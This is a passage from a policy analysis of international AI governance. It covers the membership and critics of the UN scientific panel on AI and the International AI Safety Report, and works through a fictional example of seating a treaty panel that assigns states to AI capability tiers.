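| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 22 |

Of the 40 members, 25 (63 per cent) are nationals of countries outside the Western group, but 18 (45 per cent) work outside it. The corresponding gap for IPCC authors was only about eight percentage points, although the IPCC figures group countries differently.

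Africa's figures change most. The members from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Nigeria and Senegal hold their professorships in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. The Ethiopian member works for Microsoft in Kenya. Only the South African and Ugandan members clearly work for African institutions, although the member from Burkina Faso also co-founded an AI centre at a university there. These members may know African conditions very well, but few deal with an African ministry every day.

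Only two members are American, but seven have their main post in the United States and, counting Ressa, eight hold positions at American universities. The limit on affiliations only prevents any one institution from dominating. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each.

Classifying members by nationality also hides which companies employ them. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, twice the number of American citizens on the panel. They work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the UN lists them under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy.

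### The panel's first report and its critics

The resolution that created the panel did not specify how it should write its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such matters, but the UN panel has to settle them itself, under two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, it elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Ressa as co-chairs.

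The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Neither governments nor UN staff had to approve the text. It represents a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. At the launch Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript, and said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Her account is encouraging, but she co-chairs the panel and was speaking on the day of publication, and the report did not affect any state's obligations.

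A week later, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for not explaining how it chose its priorities, weighed evidence or reached conclusions when members disagreed (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but nobody had published the declarations. The British request for public working procedures was therefore still largely unmet when the first report came out. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

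Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel based its claims about capability largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it had corrected for this, although it had itself warned that developers assess their own products. They thought that the panel, in seeking consensus, had played down disagreements that its mandate required it to document. The panel named its donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but did not publish how much each had given or on what conditions.

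The European Union has been more open about its AI experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the EU's scientific panel has 60 members, whose names the European Commission published in June 2026, and each must make a public declaration of interests. The panel's tasks include advising on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). It is probably the closest existing body to a capability-tier panel, although it helps classify models rather than states, and only for one jurisdiction.

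At the UN launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The panel has to leave policy to governments, which discussed its report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will go to a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

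### The International AI Safety Report

Another group of experts was already writing assessments of advanced AI. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair an international report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Britain paid for the work and supplied its secretariat. Bengio and his team recruited the writers, and governments nominated advisers.

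Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each named a representative to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition. About 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Governments can comment on drafts but cannot veto text, so they have a smaller role than in the IPCC, where they approve the summary line by line.

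The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. It had a similar structure and the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya. The United States had nominated an adviser for the first edition, but Time magazine reported that it declined to back the second. The United States voted against the UN panel in the same month.

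The report and the UN panel are not independent of each other. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has taken part in both. The report and the panel also both synthesise existing research, much of it the same. Agreement between them about what models can do would show that two groups had read the evidence similarly, which is weaker confirmation than a second set of measurements.

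### What states outside the frontier object to

Governments of countries that don't develop frontier AI seldom say publicly whether they trust measurements of AI capability. They complain more often about biased systems, dependence on foreign companies and lack of resources. A more balanced panel would help with only some of these problems.

Some complaints concern Western data. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would probably draw a right-handed person, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He called for data sets free from bias. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also warns about bias in systems trained on data from outside Africa, and calls for African data sets and systems that work in African languages.

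Modi and the African Union were discussing the data that models learn from, and neither disputed a capability score, but the same bias can affect tests. The UN panel found that evaluation remains concentrated in a few languages and places, and that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data. It cites machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that confused smallpox with syphilis and antibiotics with insecticides. A model that scores well in English may therefore be much less capable, or less safe, for many of its users. A state could accept the English score and still object to a tier based on it.

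Other complaints concern access. In June 2026 a directive from the US Department of Commerce forced the American company Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. A foreign university testing either model through Anthropic's public service would have suddenly lost access, and neither better data nor a fairer panel would have prevented this. Models with public weights avoid the problem because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

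Suspicion can also extend to both frontier states. Early in 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because of the risk to confidential information. This shows distrust of both countries' products, but not that India doubts American evaluators' reports on them.

The main constraint for many states is a lack of money and people. Ambassador Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, told UN News that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that some countries still struggle with connectivity and public infrastructure. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part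 in the major discussions on AI governance.

A ministry without AI specialists cannot check a capability score, no matter who produces it, much as few developing countries could check climate findings in the 1990s. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, raised concerns about both money and control at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when he said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for the very rich.

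Kenya has taken part in measuring AI capability. In November 2024 it was the only African country among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China or India. The network has since run joint tests of models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the UN panel should work with this network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As a member of the network, Kenya can help design tests, which it could not do through a seat on a panel that only reviews published research.

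The United States, a frontier state, is the only state recorded as objecting to the UN panel itself. Paraguay also voted against the appointments, but the UN's summary of the debate records no reason for its vote. China, the other frontier state, did not oppose the panel, and no state outside the frontier is recorded as objecting in February that the members worked in the West or would use American data. This is weak evidence that states outside the frontier would accept a panel that assigned tiers, because they voted before the panel had published anything and its reports cannot change their obligations. For most of them, it was also easy to support a free annual assessment of a technology they cannot examine themselves.

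## Worked example: seating a panel that assigns states to AI capability tiers

This panel and its numbers are fictional, but the evidence that bears on them is real. A treaty has 24 experts assign states to AI capability tiers. Twelve seats are for evaluators, people who have themselves tested the most capable models. The other 12 are for specialists in subjects such as computing hardware, statistics and law, and there are plenty of good nominees for those seats. Forty nominees qualify as evaluators. Of these, 34 work in the United States or China (20 citizens of those two states and 14 citizens of other countries), and only six work elsewhere.

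The shortage of evaluators is realistic. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 40 per cent of them, so nine at most, had fairly stable arrangements for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and similar tests. Thirteen were high-income countries and only three were in the two lowest income groups, so the worldwide share is presumably smaller.

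### A cap on nationalities

If the treaty copies the UN AI panel's limit of two members per nationality, at most four of the 24 members can be US or Chinese citizens. At least 20, or 83 per cent, must be citizens of other countries.

All 12 evaluators could still work in the two frontier states, because the panel could appoint four US and Chinese citizens and eight of the 14 foreigners employed there. The other 12 members would make up only half the panel, even if they all worked elsewhere.

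That is the extreme case. If the panel took four US and Chinese citizens and drew the other eight evaluators at random from the remaining 20, an average of 2.4 would work outside the frontier states, and the chance that none did would be about 2 per cent. Nobody would choose a panel at random, though, and a committee that ranked candidates by hands-on experience would favour people in or near the companies that build the models.

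Access can depend more on citizenship than on workplace. The US directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models targeted foreign nationals, whom the company could not identify in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* With the cap in place, at least 22 of the 24 members would count as foreign nationals under such an order, even if they lived in California. The treaty would have to guarantee members access regardless of citizenship.

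### Reserving seats for people who work elsewhere

Now suppose the treaty also reserves six evaluator seats for people who work outside the United States and China. If the other 12 specialists also work outside those countries, 18 of the 24 members do, or 75 per cent. But there are only six candidates for the six reserved seats, so all six must accept, pass the conflict-of-interest check and fit under the nationality cap. If three are British, the cap excludes one and a reserved seat stays empty.

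If each candidate independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all six accept is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. After a refusal, the panel can leave the seat empty, give it to someone who works in a frontier state, or give it to a weaker evaluator from elsewhere.

Four more qualified people outside the frontier states would bring the pool to ten. If each were 80 per cent likely to accept, the chance of filling six seats would rise to about 97 per cent. The quickest source is the 14 foreigners who already qualify and work in the United States or China. If four of them took posts at home, nobody would need to be trained.

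Such moves are easy to fake. A company could lend an employee to an institute in Nairobi for the length of a term and keep paying the salary. The treaty could require the institute to pay the salary and bar the member from returning to the company for a year or two afterwards. Few people would accept those terms, though, because the right to return is usually what makes a secondment attractive.

Training creates new evaluators instead of moving existing ones, but it takes years and requires access to the models. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence for AI capacity-building in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a global fund. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* puts the fund's initial target at about three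 billion dollars and reports that the closing declaration of an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 named no donors. Without an agreement with a frontier company, a centre could train good statisticians but hardly evaluators of the most capable models.

Reserved seats may also go mostly to rich countries. "Elsewhere" includes London, where the British government has one of the best-known evaluation teams. If five of the six candidates work in Europe, the rule does little for Africa or South Asia.

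### The voting rule

Suppose that placing a state in a tier requires 18 votes, three-fourths of the panel. Any seven members can block a finding, so the four US and Chinese citizens cannot do so alone. The members who work in the two frontier states might be able to, depending on how the reserved seats are filled. The table assumes that all 12 specialists work outside those two states.

| Arrangement | Members who work in the US or China | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Can they block alone? |
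|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality cap only | Up to 12 of 24 | 18 | 7 | Yes |
| Six reserved seats, all filled | 6 of 24 | 18 | 7 | No |
| One refusal, seat goes to someone in a frontier state | 7 of 24 | 18 | 7 | Yes |
| One refusal, seat left empty | 6 of 23 | 18 | 6 | Yes |
| Four reserved seats, two-thirds vote | 8 of 24 | 16 | 9 | No |

With six reserved seats, a single refusal is enough to create a blocking group even if the seat stays empty, because three-fourths of 23 still rounds up to 18 votes. Only appointing a weaker evaluator from elsewhere would prevent this.

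Reserving four seats and requiring two-thirds of the votes is sturdier. If each of the six candidates were 80 per cent likely to accept, the panel could fill the seats about 90 per cent of the time. The members in frontier states would have eight votes, one too few to block a finding. The disadvantage is that a finding could pass even if eight of the 12 evaluators, the people who had tested the models, voted against it. That would be a strange result, and the panel would have to explain it. Still, this looks like the better starting point until the pool grows.

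Other groups can also reach seven votes. The cap applies to countries, not alliances, so four European Union states with two members each would have eight. If the seats followed the regional spread of the Committee for Development Policy, the seven African members could block a finding on their own. The 12 evaluators could block under either voting rule, which is easier to defend. Members serve in a personal capacity and might never vote with their region or colleagues, but a state that dislikes a finding will still count votes this way.

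The effect of a blocking vote depends on which tier a state occupies when the panel cannot agree. If the state stays in its old tier, seven members can protect a state that would otherwise face inspections. The treaty could instead place a state provisionally according to its measured computing power and require 18 votes to move it, but seven members could then keep a state under inspection when it no longer warrants it. The choice between these rules depends on which mistake the drafters consider worse.

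### What published proposals say about membership

Published drafts of AI treaties give more detail on which governments supervise the experts than on who the experts should be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose banning training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitoring those above 10^22. A technical body would administer the limits under an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the two would jointly appoint its head. The article that creates the body has no rule on the nationality or expertise of its staff.

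Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. They allow for the council to grow, but until it did, other states would have little protection, because only inspectors representing the United States and China would approve training runs between the two limits.

The draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two people from the same institute, shares control more widely. Under *Article III*, the council has 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected with regard to geography. When all 15 are present, eight votes can pass a technical change, so the ten elected states could pass one even if the United States and China both objected. This article has no staffing rule either. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the text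 as an illustration by people who are not policymakers.

Researchers at Oxford gave more attention to the experts, though they were designing the UN's assessment panel rather than a treaty body. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends a committee of 15 to 20 experts under a council of 40 states. The related *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would exclude anyone with direct ties to industry or government. In the fictional case, that rule could exclude the people for whom the seats are reserved. If three of the six evaluators outside the frontier states work for government institutes, only three candidates remain.

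Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would relax a limit on AI training. He expects governments to disagree with such a council because they may weigh unemployment against loss of control over AI differently, or may be more or less cautious. He therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limit and that the parties agree to them, or perhaps a designated subset of the parties if unanimity is unlikely.

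For tiers, this suggests that states should write the criteria and the panel should only apply them. Some criteria would leave the panel more judgement than others. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists possible tests for membership of a group of AI-leading states, including national capabilities, legal control over leading developers, concentration of talent and regulatory frameworks. A panel could measure computing power and establish which state has jurisdiction over a company, but grading regulation would require members to judge one another's governments.

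Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, issued a statement in September asking UN members to consider a body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. This is close to a tier panel, because someone would have to determine that a threshold had been crossed. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, so a panel staffed only from the signatories would lack most of the evaluators in the fictional pool.

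### Who appoints the members

Government nomination gives states a reason to accept the members, but each government sees only its own candidates. The panel's limits on nationality, workplace and skill interact, so someone has to choose the panel as a whole. The UN Secretary-General could do that, as with the UN AI panel, but the choice would be as opaque as it is for the Committee for Development Policy, and the panel's quality would depend on one official. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, note that Guterres's departure comes at a critical moment for AI governance. The United States and China can each use their Security Council veto against a candidate for his post, which gives both frontier states influence over whoever draws up the list.

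An independent appointment committee would remove some of that influence. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* reports that one draft of the rules for the UN AI panel included such a committee, and calls the next draft a "clear regression". Someone would also have to choose the committee's members, so part of the argument about balance would shift to that choice.

A reasonable compromise is open nomination, a committee that publishes its criteria and a ranked reserve list, and a vote by the parties on the whole slate. The parties could also remove one name by a two-thirds vote, which would have given Ukraine a way to challenge the Russian member of the UN panel. States without evaluators could nominate advisers to comment on drafts, as Rwanda and the Philippines did for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

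### Disclosure and voting on one's own state

Public declarations of interest would let outsiders check who holds shares in an AI company, but some company experts will refuse to publish their finances. Government evaluators may be unable to describe classified work, and a rule like the Montreal Protocol's would then bar them from related decisions. With so few candidates, the panel could let members disclose sensitive details privately to an outside ethics officer and publish only the officer's conclusion.

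Members should probably not vote on the tier of a state that employs them or whose citizenship they hold. If two Americans withdraw from the US case, 22 members remain and little changes. Excluding everyone who works in the United States could remove six of the 12 evaluators. Those excluded could still answer questions before leaving, as recused members of the Montreal panel may, but the remaining evaluators would have to know enough to challenge their answers.

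### A second team

A second team that repeats the analysis can catch errors, and it gives a state that distrusts the panel another result to examine. The team would need its own data and tests, like the two networks that measured CFC-11. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to verify compliance in parallel. This would reassure those two governments but leave every other state dependent on their results.

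The shortage of evaluators is a problem here too. If all six evaluators outside the frontier states sit on the panel, the second team has to recruit from the 28 who remain in the United States and China. If the six joined the second team instead, they would produce measurements and not just review them, but every evaluator who voted would work in a frontier state. With ten evaluators outside the frontier states, the treaty could put six on the panel and four on the team.

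The treaty also has to specify what happens when the teams disagree. Publishing both results and letting the panel decide is slower than choosing one automatically, but always using the lower result would reward a company that hid its best model from one team.

### Minority views and the right to reply

Published minority views show states how firm a finding is. They also give a government that disagrees with the finding a text to quote, and governments may press their nationals on the panel to write one. Publishing the reasons and the vote count without names would reduce that pressure, although with 24 members people will often guess who dissented.

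A state being classified should see the draft finding, correct errors and have its reply published beside the panel's answer, because it knows its own data centres better than anyone. This takes time, and if capability doubles every four to seven months, the rate the UN panel gave for certain software tasks, it grows by 22 to 41 per cent in two months. Both treaty drafts allow urgent changes to technical limits to take effect at once for 30 days, after which the council must approve them. A provisional tier could work the same way while the state prepares its reply. The state should have to submit its data before the panel drafts its finding, so that it cannot hold evidence back and use it to restart the process.

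### Who may overrule the panel

Under the two-state council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States could veto its own classification. Having all parties vote on whether to overturn a finding avoids this, but the size of the required majority matters. If all 193 UN members joined, two-thirds would be 129 votes, so the 134 members of the Group of 77 could overturn any finding by voting together. Three-fourths would be 145 votes, so the group would need 11 more states, and 49 states could uphold a finding.

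A bloc can also hold votes formally. In the conference that will monitor the Council of Europe's AI convention, the European Commission is seeking votes in proportion to the number of EU member states, according to CADE's *EU moves to ratify international treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights*. With 27 votes, the EU would have more than half of the 49 needed to uphold a finding.

A three-fourths majority therefore seems safer, and the state being classified should not vote. The parties should be able to delay a finding or return it with reasons, but not write a new one. These rules would not stop a frontier state from leaving the treaty. The best argument for a two-state veto is that it makes leaving less likely, but it would also make the panel much less useful to everyone else.

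### Signs that the design is failing

Some problems would show before any state formally rejected a finding:

- A reserved seat stays empty for more than six months, or goes to someone who moved abroad just before applying.
- Members who share a workplace country or region vote together on most contested cases, and rarely against their government's public position.
- States from rival blocs make the same objection to the method. If only the states facing new costs object, the panel may be working properly.
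- The two teams keep disagreeing, or agree only because they use the same tests.
- A company or frontier state delays access until just before the panel's deadline.
- Findings describe models that newer ones have already replaced.
- The parties delay findings against powerful states and let similar findings against weak ones stand.
- Groups of states start publishing their own tiers.

The last sign would need careful interpretation. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that 29 states, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. An organisation with broad aims can coexist with a tier panel. But if its members began using its measurements to dispute their tiers, the panel would have lost their trust, or would at least have a competitor to answer.
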